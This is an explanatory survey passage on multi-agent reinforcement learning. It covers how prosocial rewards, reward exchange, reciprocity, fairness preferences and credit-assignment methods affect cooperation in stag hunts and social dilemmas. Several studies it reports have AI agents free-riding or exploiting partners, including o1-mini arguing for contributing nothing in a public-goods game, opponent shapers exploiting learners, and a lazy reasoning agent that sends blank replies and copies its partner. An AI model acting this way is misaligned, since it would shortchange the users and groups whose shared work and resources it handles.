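
### Let one agent value its partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what a designer can do with control of only one agent in a pair. They trained that agent on

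(1 − *α*) × its own reward + *α* × its partner's reward.

An agent with *α* = 0 is selfish. An agent with *α* = 0.5 learns from the average of the two payoffs and is called prosocial.

In the two-agent hunt, averaging lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-third. If the partner hunts with probability *p*, an agent that joins raises the pair's average payoff by 0.6*p* × 10/2 = 3*p* through extra catches. Its effort lowers the average by 1, because its cost of 2 is spread over two agents. The partner's cost is the same either way. Joining therefore raises the average payoff when 3*p* is above 1. For other values of *α*, the threshold is 2(1 − *α*)/3.

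The improvement in the example comes from sharing the costs as well as the prey, which gives an agent the same incentive to join as common reward does. The agents already share the prey equally, so dividing it equally again would leave the threshold at two-thirds. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues, whose predators stopped hunting when they shared the prey but kept their own costs.

Suppose only one agent is prosocial and both start by hunting half the time. The prosocial agent is above its threshold of one-third, so it learns to hunt more. Its selfish partner is below its threshold of two-thirds, so at first it learns to hunt less. If both follow the gradient of their expected reward at the same speed, the outcome depends on whether their starting probabilities of hunting add up to more than 1. Agents that start at 55% and 50% end up hunting together, while agents that start at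 45% and 50% end up idling. Two selfish agents would idle from either start, and two prosocial agents would hunt from either. Making one agent prosocial therefore turns certain failure into roughly even odds. Each agent's own payoff is 1 if the pair succeeds, so a designer who cares about only one agent can still gain by making it prosocial.

In their own experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a stag hunt where joint hunting paid 2 each, foraging paid 1, and they varied the payoff for hunting alone. One prosocial agent led to joint hunting almost as reliably as two. The effect was less consistent in games where the agents moved around a grid:

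- **Harvest:** an agent could take a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2. One prosocial agent helped, because untrained agents often came across mature plants by accident and so could learn that waiting paid.
- **Markov Stag Hunt:** both agents gained 5 points by stepping on a stag together, but an agent that did so alone lost points. One prosocial agent helped little. The stag chased the nearest agent, which usually met it alone and learned to avoid it, even if it was prosocial.

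Groups of five were also harder to influence. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased joint hunting when the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence when every agent played with every other. In another game, where the lowest effort among the five determined what they all gained, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

The four-agent hunt shows how this can happen. If every agent learned from the average payoff of all four, its own cost would count for only 2/4 = 0.5, and hunting would be worthwhile when 3*p*³ is above 0.5. Each partner would need to hunt about 55% of the time, down from 87%, so agents that start at 50% would still learn to idle.

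Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that prosocial agents have drawbacks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner can benefit from the prosocial agent's cooperation without cooperating itself. If the partner isn't learning, or learns too slowly, the prosocial agent may keep making an effort that lowers its own reward and that the partner never matches. Adding the partner's reward also makes the training signal noisier when an agent has little influence on what its partner receives.

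Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, added a guilt penalty that reduced an agent's reward when its partner received less than the agent believed the partner expected. In one of their stag hunts, each agent got 40 if both hunted and 20 if both refused, while an agent that hunted alone got 0 and its partner got 30. If the partner expects 25, it falls 5 short when both refuse. A penalty of more than 4 per missing point then makes refusing worse than hunting alone, and joint hunting becomes the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes. This works because an agent that hunts alone raises its partner's reward from 20 to 30. In the two-agent hunt above, an idle partner gets 0 whether or not the agent hunts, so guilt would not give either agent a reason to hunt first.

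### Change the rewards during training

The designer can also train agents with easier payoffs and then restore the real ones. In the two-agent hunt, if the cost of effort is *c*, an agent does better by hunting when its partner hunts more than *c*/3 of the time. At a cost of 0.5, the threshold is one-sixth, so agents that start by acting at random learn to hunt. When the cost returns to 2, each agent's partner nearly always hunts, so both have reason to continue.

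A designer may not know which change to the rewards will help. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) trains agents on many randomly altered versions of the rewards, tests the resulting policies on the real rewards and keeps the best. Suppose the designer draws the cost of hunting at random between 0 and 4. A pair that starts at random learns to hunt together if the cost is below 1.5, which happens in 37.5% of draws. With ten independent draws, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt together is 99%. This takes ten training runs instead of one, and in a complex task the designer still has to choose which rewards to vary.

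Removing a tempting alternative has a similar effect. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Suppose the cost of 2 consists of 0.5 in effort and 1.5 that the agent could have earned from small prey. If the designer leaves small prey out of early training, the cost falls to 0.5 and the threshold falls to one-sixth. The designer can add the small prey back once the agents reliably hunt together.

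None of these changes will help if the agents never catch the prey together. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away, agents seldom stepped on it together by chance, so they never learned to hunt it, even with fairly large penalties for meeting it alone. A designer could start such agents on either side of the prey, where random moves will sometimes produce a catch, and gradually start them farther apart as they improve.

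## Remove the incentive to hold back

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that have learned to hunt together will unlearn it, because each gains by stopping. In the earlier hunting example, two agents that hunt together get 0.25 each. If only one hunts, it gets −0.5 and its idle partner gets 0.5. If neither hunts, both get 0. Joint hunting can last only if the reward for idling falls or the reward for hunting rises.

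### Lions that tolerate laggards

Animals might discourage companions from holding back by reciprocity, helping only those that help them, or by punishing those that hold back. Craig Packer examined the obstacles to reciprocity in *Constraints on the evolution of reciprocity* (1988), using cooperative hunting as his case. There is still little evidence that hunting animals overcome these obstacles.

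Some of the best tests come from lions defending territory. Heinsohn and Packer (1995), in *Complex cooperative strategies in group-territorial African lions*, played recorded roars to lionesses to simulate intruders. Some lionesses consistently led the approach, while others lagged behind and avoided the risk of a fight. The leaders recognised the laggards but did not punish them. When help was most needed, some lionesses joined in, but others lagged even farther behind. Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995), in *Cooperation in male lions*, found that males approached the roars of strange males whether or not their companions were kin and however those companions behaved, and concluded that this cooperation was based on mutualism.

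A lioness may have little to gain by punishing a laggard. She alone risks injury if she attacks it, but every member of the pride benefits if the laggard reforms, so each does better to leave the punishment to another. Refusing to hunt in protest would also hurt the companions that did their part. Boza and Számadó cite estimates that about four to seven lions must work together to catch difficult prey. A pride with more hunters than that may lose little when one hangs back.

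None of this rules out reciprocity among animals in general. Experiments with several non-primate species have found that animals take a partner's recent behaviour into account, and long-term partners may tolerate short-term imbalances that look like unpunished cheating. Biologists also disagree about how strict an exchange must be to count as reciprocity. But a designer who expects agents to discipline one another cannot cite animals that hunt together as proof that this works.

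### Exchange rewards

A designer can change the payoffs directly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied reward exchange, in which each of *n* agents keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If agent *i* earns *R*ᵢ, it ends up with

*R*ᵢ′ = *sR*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

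At *s* = 1, each agent keeps all of its own reward. At *s* = 1/*n*, every agent gets the group's average, which gives the same incentives as common reward. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. It lies between 1/*n* and 1, and a lower value means a stronger conflict between individual and group interests.

In the two-agent hunt, an agent that idles beside a hunter ends up with 0.5*s* − 0.5(1 − *s*) = *s* − 0.5. Two hunters still get 0.25 each, so hunting beside a hunter is better than idling when *s* is below 0.75. An agent that hunts beside an idler ends up with 0.5 − *s*, which is better than 0 only when *s* is below 0.5.

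| Fraction kept | Both hunt | Hunts while the other idles | Idles while the other hunts | Both idle | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hunting is never worse |

Partial exchange therefore first turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For *s* between 0.5 and 0.75, hunting yields more reward than idling if the partner hunts with a probability above 4*s* − 2. This threshold is 40% at *s* = 0.6, so agents that start by choosing at random learn to hunt. At *s* = 0.7 it is 80%, and they learn to idle. Agents that start out likely to hunt need less exchange than agents that have already learned to idle.

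Even at *s* = 0.5, an agent whose partner idles does equally well by hunting or idling, because hunting this prey alone just breaks even. No permitted amount of exchange therefore makes hunting strictly better in every case. If a lone hunter succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, hunting would be better at any *s* below 0.6.

As with prosocial agents, this works only because the agents pass on their costs along with their prey. Exchange leaves an agent's share of the catch as it was but makes it bear only a fraction *s* of its own effort cost. With *N* agents sharing the prey, the joining condition becomes

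(marginal gain) × *V*/*N* > *s* × *c*.

In the earlier group of six, blocking took an effort of 1 but added only 0.73 to an agent's reward. Blocking becomes worthwhile once each agent keeps less than 73% of its reward. But an agent that has not yet discovered blocking gets only 0.14 × 10/6 = 0.23 from joining the chase, so *s* has to fall below 0.23 before that agent has a reason to leave its place.

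Exchange can also produce cooperation in stages. In an example from Willis and colleagues, *n* players contribute money to a fund that multiplies it and divides the total equally among them. Contributions up to a certain amount earn a higher multiplier than those beyond it. A player gains by contributing when *s* is below the multiplier divided by *n*. With ten players and multipliers of 5 and 2, each player contributes the first part when *s* falls below 0.5 and the rest when it falls below 0.2.

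### Measure how much exchange a game needs

Most simulated hunts are too complicated for this algebra, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time, so that each learned how the environment worked before it had to deal with many others. They then lowered *s* in steps and continued training. The estimate is the largest *s* at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any *s*. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish habits, and the exchange has to be strong enough to overcome those habits.

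They tried three games, with five training runs each:

- **Commons Harvest:** seven agents pick apples, which regrow faster when more are left nearby. A patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.
- **Clean Up:** seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing by itself.
- **Externality Mushrooms:** five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and others that reward the whole group or everyone else.

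In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. With seven agents, the average total rose from 295 at *s* = 0.33 to 540 at *s* = 0.29, so the self-interest level is at least 0.29 and below 0.33. At 0.29, an agent still weighs its own reward two and a half times as heavily as each companion's. In Clean Up, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. One agent there ended up cleaning full-time, and its reward came from its share of the apples the others picked.

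The upper limit for Clean Up is weakly supported. The total was 4,173 at *s* = 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, and the difference counted as significant only because Willis and colleagues set a lenient threshold. The method also measures cooperation against the best total that the learning agents reached, which may be poor. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven cooperating agents did together, so all seven would have earned more under common reward if six had stayed out of the way.

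Exchange did not help in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that rewards the whole group. Agents whose companions were not introduced gradually during training never learned this and ate almost only the kind that rewards the eater alone. The group did badly because its agents failed to learn, although the result looked like a conflict of interest. A designer who sees the same pattern should try making training easier before redistributing reward.

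Willis and colleagues also trained new agents at fixed values of *s*, starting from policies that had learned the first two games alone. Agents that kept all their reward did not learn to cooperate. Those trained at the self-interest level did best in both games, slightly ahead of those on common reward, perhaps because each agent's reward still showed the effect of its own actions. Agents that kept slightly more than the self-interest level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. This fits the stag hunt in the table, where agents without selfish habits need to exchange less reward.

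A designer who sets every agent's reward can simply impose reward exchange. If the agents belong to different owners, each owner would do best if the others exchanged rewards while its own agent kept its reward, so the scheme needs a commitment that nobody can withdraw.

### Agents that return favours and injuries

Someone who controls only one agent can still try to influence what the others learn. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, trained agents called Reciprocators to do this. A Reciprocator estimates how much its partner's latest action changed its own expected reward, compared with what the partner's usual behaviour would have brought. It keeps a running balance:

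new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner.

The Reciprocator receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus equal to the old balance times its influence on the partner. Suppose the balance starts at 0 and the partner raises the Reciprocator's expected reward by 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's by 1, it earns a bonus of 2 × 1 = 2, and the balance falls to 1. If the partner had instead lowered the Reciprocator's expected reward by 2, the Reciprocator would earn the same bonus by lowering the partner's by 1, since −2 × −1 = 2. The bonus makes helping more rewarding for the partner and harming less rewarding, without any special action for punishment.

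In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 for mutual defection. An ordinary learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. Zhou and colleagues also used a game called Coins, where an agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin belonged to it. Two Reciprocators soon left each other's coins alone, and ordinary learners paired with a Reciprocator also picked up more of their own coins.

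The Reciprocator's effect on an ordinary learner wasn't stable when the agents learned the dilemma from sampled play. Once the learner cooperated predictably, the Reciprocator came to expect it, and the cooperation no longer counted as influence. The bonus faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner, until the learner defected more and the cycle started again. Zhou and colleagues also chose the weight of the bonus by hand, gave agents a full view of the game, including everyone's rewards, and tested only pairs. In a larger hunting group, a Reciprocator that responds to one idler by withdrawing its effort would also penalize the agents that are hunting, so the signal to the idler would be much less precise.

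*Opponent shaping* goes further by rewarding an agent for influencing how others learn. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extends a method called SHAPER from two agents to groups of three to five. Ordinary learners play 1,000 episodes against a shaper and update after each one. The shaper updates only after the whole series, so it is rewarded for early moves that lead the others to learn behaviour that benefits it later. An older method, LOLA, instead predicts the others' next learning step, and it generally did worse in these experiments.

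A single shaper raised the total reward in small groups, but this gain shrank as the groups grew. Shapers also tended to exploit the ordinary learners. In the snowdrift game, where only one agent needs to clear the road, adding shapers raised the total reward because they more easily settled which learner would clear it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the agents were shapers and fell when shapers became the majority.

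Shapers had the most trouble in games where a majority had to cooperate. Souly and colleagues call one of these games a stag hunt, but idlers share the catch, so an agent can gain by free-riding. With five agents, a hunt needs three hunters, and each hunter adds 1.2 to everybody's payoff but gives up 3 of its own. The third hunter gains 0.6 by making the hunt succeed, but a fourth would lose 1.8, so this is a threshold game like Boza and Számadó's. In a three-agent version, two shapers divided the roles, with one hunting and the other idling, but shapers did not manage this in larger groups.

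### Agents that prefer equal rewards

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave agents a concern for both the size and the equality of rewards. For two agents with positive expected future rewards, each maximises

*u* = (*α* × own^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × other's^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 1, this is an ordinary weighted average, the same as reward exchange with *s* = *α*. A lower *ρ* gives more weight to whichever agent has less. With equal weights and *ρ* = 0.5, rewards of 5 and 5 are worth 5, but rewards of 9 and 1 are worth (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1)² = 4, although both pairs total 10.

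They tested pairs of agents in versions of the apple games above. In the river-cleaning game, they made half of all cleaning attempts fail, so that one cleaner could hardly keep up. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten training runs with the fairness preference. When the total reward was split equally instead, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. The pairs spent about the same total time cleaning in both cases, but those with the equal split earned 42% less reward. When cleaning always worked, only six of ten pairs with the fairness preference shared the job, which suggests that part of the benefit came from making a second cleaner necessary.

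The preference also needs some tuning. The best results used *α* = 0.3, so each agent gave its partner's reward more than twice the weight of its own. When *α* was very small, equality collapsed. In the apple-harvesting game, Wei and colleagues compared the methods in a single training run, and fairness alone did not prevent over-harvesting in groups of five. Learning was also slow, partly because a partner's reward adds noise.

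### Language models in public-goods games

Researchers have tested language-model agents in similar dilemmas, mostly by prompting them rather than training them on the game's reward. The results therefore show what the models already tend to do, not what they would learn from a reward rule.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to its owner, so an agent earns more by keeping it, whatever the others do. Before each round, agents could join a group whose members had 20 extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing other agents.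 Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

Deterring an agent from contributing nothing takes only one token from each of the other six, provided they all punish it. The agent saves 20 × (1 − 0.23) = 15.4 tokens by not contributing, but loses 18 to the punishment. If only five punish it, it loses 15 and still gains 0.4 tokens. But each punisher would rather keep its token, so the group faces a second dilemma over who will punish.

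| Model | Average contribution | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

People in the original version of the experiment contributed about 18 tokens and used punishment more than reward. Every language model used reward more than punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models built for reasoning tend to free-ride, and o1-mini's written explanations do include arguments for contributing nothing to maximise its payoff. But the o3-mini results fit that conclusion poorly, because the model contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings. The high setting had only one run, and the other comparisons are between models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. All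 of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a weak guide to current models.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested much larger groups by asking each model to write its strategy as a computer program. They asked small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for either selfish or collective strategies in three games: a public-goods game, a threshold game in which half the group must contribute, and a game with a shared resource that agents can exhaust. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude (selfish or collective) of higher-scoring users. Of these tests, this simulation is the closest to training on reward, although the models themselves did not change.

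| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. In the public-goods game, each contribution doubles before the group divides it, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Under the reward-exchange rule, the self-interest level would fall from 0.5 to 0.03. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them. The simulation leaves out communication, reputation and product loyalty, so it shows the direction in which copying shifts behavior but does not predict what real users will do.

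### When an idle agent is not a free-rider

Agents working for different people often compete for a limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that coordinated for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one task, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

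Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, though the teams also faced different sets of jobs. This resembles the wolves that held back in larger packs, but the payoffs differ. A wolf that hangs back can still eat from the kill, whereas an agent that submits no jobs gets nothing done for its user. The idle agent therefore isn't free-riding, and a rule that made idling less rewarding wouldn't address the cause.

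Without changing any rewards, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. Comparing teams with the coordinator does not isolate the effect of incentives, because the coordinator also sees every user's request from the start.

Some teams failed because agents did not know what the others wanted. In another task, agents placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request. The agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

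## Credit each agent for its own contribution

A wolf may hold back in a hunt to avoid a dangerous elk, but an agent under common reward has no such motive. It may still learn to idle, because in a large group the other agents' actions can hide its own effect on the reward.

Suppose each agent hunts its own prey, worth 10, succeeds 30% of the time and spends 1 in effort. Each hunt then adds an average of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to the total reward, which every agent receives. To learn this, an agent has to compare the average total when it hunts with the average when it idles, while the others hunt or idle at random. An agent alone needs about 42 trials, half of them spent idling, before the gap of 2 is twice its standard error. In a group of six it needs about 270, and in a group of twenty more than 900.

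Noise alone would slow the agent's learning, but it can push the policy toward either hunting or idling. An agent that drifts into idling seldom hunts, so it collects little evidence that hunting helps.

A teammate's skill can also discourage an agent from learning. Suppose a trained hunter succeeds 50% of the time alone. A beginner that moves at random gets in its way and lowers the rate to 40%, although with practice it could raise the rate to 70%. Early in training, the beginner gets more reward by standing still. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem and described it in simple two-agent games, where one agent learned a useful policy and the other stayed passive because its exploration would have disturbed the first.

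### Compare the result with and without the agent

One remedy is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999. If *G* is the group's result, agent *i* receives

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all agents) − *G*(all agents except *i*).

The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so any action that raises *D*ᵢ raises *G* by the same amount, and the agent has the same incentives as under common reward. Subtracting the second term removes much of the variation that the other agents cause. In the example with separate prey, it removes all of that variation, so an agent needs about 42 trials regardless of group size.

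Now take two hunters that can help each other. Hunter A alone earns 3, hunter B alone earns 0, and together they earn 5. Their difference rewards are

- *D*_A = 5 − 0 = 5;
- *D*_B = 5 − 3 = 2.

These add up to 7, because each includes the extra 2 that the pair earns only by hunting together. This is harmless in training, where the designer can set the rewards to any values, and matters only if the agents have to divide a real catch of 5.

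Difference rewards do not help the beginner that gets in a skilled hunter's way. Its presence lowers the success rate by ten points, so its difference reward is negative and it still learns not to move. Difference rewards can also give no credit where several agents must act together. If a hunt needs three hunters and only one turns up, the hunt fails with or without that hunter. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a variant called D++ that deals with this by adding imaginary copies of the agent and measuring how the result changes.

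To compute a difference reward exactly, the designer needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and run it again without the agent. That takes one extra run per agent, with the same random events each time so that luck doesn't enter the comparison. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the extra runs. A central network, the critic, learns to predict the group's future reward *Q* for any combination of actions. The agent's credit for action *a* is

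*Q*(*a*, others' actions) − Σ_b *π*ᵢ(*b*) × *Q*(*b*, others' actions),

where *π*ᵢ(*b*) is the probability that agent *i* chooses action *b*. The sum is what the group could expect if the agent chose again at random from its own policy while the others did the same as before.

Suppose B is hunting and A hunts half the time. The expected result is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, so A gets a credit of 2.5 for hunting and −2.5 for idling. If A is hunting and B hunts half the time, the expected result is 4, so B gets a credit of 1 for hunting and −1 for idling. The difference between the credits for hunting and idling is 5 for A and 2 for B, the same as their difference rewards.

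The accuracy of COMA's credit depends on how accurate the critic's predictions are, including those for actions the agent didn't take. Moghaddasi tested this in a simulated wildfire with eight agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft), each choosing among 20 actions per step. The score was the average burning time across the map, so lower was better. Over eight training runs per method, agents trained on a common reward scored 26.6% and agents trained on difference rewards scored 20.9%. Agents trained with a COMA-style critic did no better than those trained on a common reward.

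The critics did well on the usual accuracy check, explaining about 90% of the variation in the group's future reward, but the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Both can be true because a single action's effect can be much smaller than the critic's error. For example, if future reward has a standard deviation of 10, a critic that explains 90% of the variance still has a typical error of about 3, while a single action might change the result by only 0.1. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although these do different jobs.

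Rewarding each agent for its own activity was not enough either. Moghaddasi also tried rewarding agents for each patch of ground they treated beside the fire, and they did worse than agents on difference rewards in every matched pair of runs. Two agents that treated the same patch both received this reward, whereas neither would have received a difference reward for it.

The difference rewards in this experiment covered only one step, so an agent that cleared a firebreak well ahead of the flames got no reward for the burning it prevented later. They still gave the best results. However, the experiment used only one simulator and one learning algorithm, and a better critic might remove their advantage.

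### Divide the result among the agents

In value decomposition, the remedy that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, each agent has a network that values its possible actions from its own observations. Training adjusts the networks together until their sum matches the group's reward:

*Q*_total = *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Q*_N.

Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own network. The method needs no replays, and during training it uses only the group's reward and what each agent saw and did.

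If A and B try all four combinations of hunting and idling equally often, and two idlers earn 0, the best-fitting sum makes hunting worth 4 more than idling for A and 1 more for B. This sum predicts 4.5 for a joint hunt that earns 5, because a sum of separate values can't represent a gain that needs both hunters. QMIX, which combines the values more flexibly, can represent all four results. The credit also depends on which actions the agents try. If A always hunts, B's hunting is only ever seen to raise the result from 3 to 5, so it gets a value of 2 rather than 1.

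The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a rule for dividing a result fairly. Let the agents join the group one at a time, and record how much each adds when it joins. An agent's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

- If A joins first, A adds 3 and B adds 2.
- If B joins first, B adds 0 and A adds 5.

A's share is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and B's is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, which add up to 5. For *n* agents, with *v*(*S*) the result of a subgroup *S*, the share is

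*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every subgroup *S* that leaves out agent *i*, |*S*| is its size, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those agents join before *i*. Agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that never changes the result gets nothing.

A Shapley share can be fair and still give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose hunting lowers B's reward by 1.5 but B's help gains the group 2, so B ought to hunt. With its difference reward of 2, B gains 0.5 overall by hunting. With its Shapley share of 1, it loses 0.5 and does better to idle. A designer who wants agents to work whenever it benefits the group should therefore prefer difference rewards, and keep Shapley shares for cases where the credits must add up to the actual result.

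The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Credit for A and B | What the designer needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 5 and 2 | The same hunt without the agent | One replay per agent |
| COMA | 2.5 and 1, if the partner hunts and the agent hunts half the time | A critic that sees every agent's action | Training the critic, then one prediction per possible action |
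| Value decomposition | 4 and 1, if the agents try everything equally often | The group's reward and each agent's observations and actions | Little |
| Shapley value | 4 and 1 | The result for every subgroup | Up to 2ⁿ subgroups |

Six agents can form 64 subgroups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form over a million. Designers can instead average over a random sample of joining orders, though the result is less accurate. Agents that have always trained together may also do badly in a group of two because they haven't practiced in one, which distorts the shares of credit.

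Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a way to compute Shapley shares for teams of language models. To estimate how a team would score without certain agents, they would replay a conversation up to the first message from any of those agents. The remaining agents would then write new messages, while the absent ones output nothing or are replaced by basic models. They say the shares add up to the team's score, but this holds only if the team would score zero with every agent absent, which may not be true when basic models fill in. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

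### A language-model team in which one agent did the work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in a two-agent team solving mathematics problems. A planning agent broke each problem down and checked progress, and a reasoning agent was supposed to do the calculations. Both ran on the same model with different instructions. The training method, ReMA, gave every turn of a conversation the same credit for the final answer.

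In one conversation, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ellipse". The planner worked out the whole answer itself, but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank message and then repeated 2,520.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to the training loss. ReMA divides the learning signal by the number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so training strengthens the choices in the shorter conversation more. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns.

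They add that the bias favours short conversations even when both fail, because training penalizes the shorter one less, but their formula implies the opposite. Dividing by two instead of four also doubles the penalty, so a failed short conversation should lose more. The loss favours shorter conversations only among successful ones, which makes it a weaker explanation on problems that the team usually gets wrong.

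To measure an agent's influence, they remove one of its messages and see how the probability of the next message changes:

influence = log *p*(next message, given this one) − log *p*(next message, without it).

If a message raises the probability of the next one from 0.1 to 0.4, its influence is log 0.4 − log 0.1 = log 4, or about 1.4. A blank reply that doesn't change the probability scores 0. To reduce noise, the method averages over messages with nearly the same meaning from other attempts. It then adds a small bonus for influence to the ordinary credit. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, so anyone who copies the formula has to reverse its sign for the bonus to encourage influence.

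Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. The revised method removed the division by the number of turns, added the influence bonus, and taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again. Both agents' influence then rose. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | One agent | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, revised method |
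|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

With ReMA, adding a second agent made the results worse. On one benchmark of olympiad problems, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 52.3% with the full revised method. It scored 47.9% when the division by turns was restored, 45.3% without the influence bonus and 50.6% without restarts, so restarts explain little of the gain there. Telling ReMA's agents not to give trivial replies had also helped slightly, raising its score on another benchmark from 74.4% to 75.6%.

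Influence is still a poor measure of contribution, because a persuasive mistake can change the next message as much as a good idea does. The measure also doesn't compare the team's final result with and without the agent. The models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

### How much separate credit does a team need?

Later work has tried both more precise credit and none. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), language-model agents search documents for contradictions. Under a team reward, an agent that makes only wrong claims gets the same reward as those that found the contradictions. Shapley credit splits the credit for a finding among the agents that made it and subtracts each wrong claim from its author's credit. When agents were instead rewarded for their own success, by training step 40 an agent had more than doubled its score when working alone, but groups of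 such agents did worse than untrained groups.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive method for systems in which sub-agents report to a main agent. A judge rates whether each report was useful evidence. A helpful report isn't penalised when the team fails, a harmful one isn't rewarded when the team succeeds, and a neutral one receives the team's credit unchanged. This needs no replays, but it relies on the judge recognising useful evidence.

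The best evidence that a team can learn without separate credit for each agent comes from *Avalon-M1*, which used a single collective signal to train one model to play every member of teams of up to nine agents. Over 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The paper also cites earlier work in StarCraft, where agents trained on team reward alone performed as well as those trained with methods designed to assign credit.

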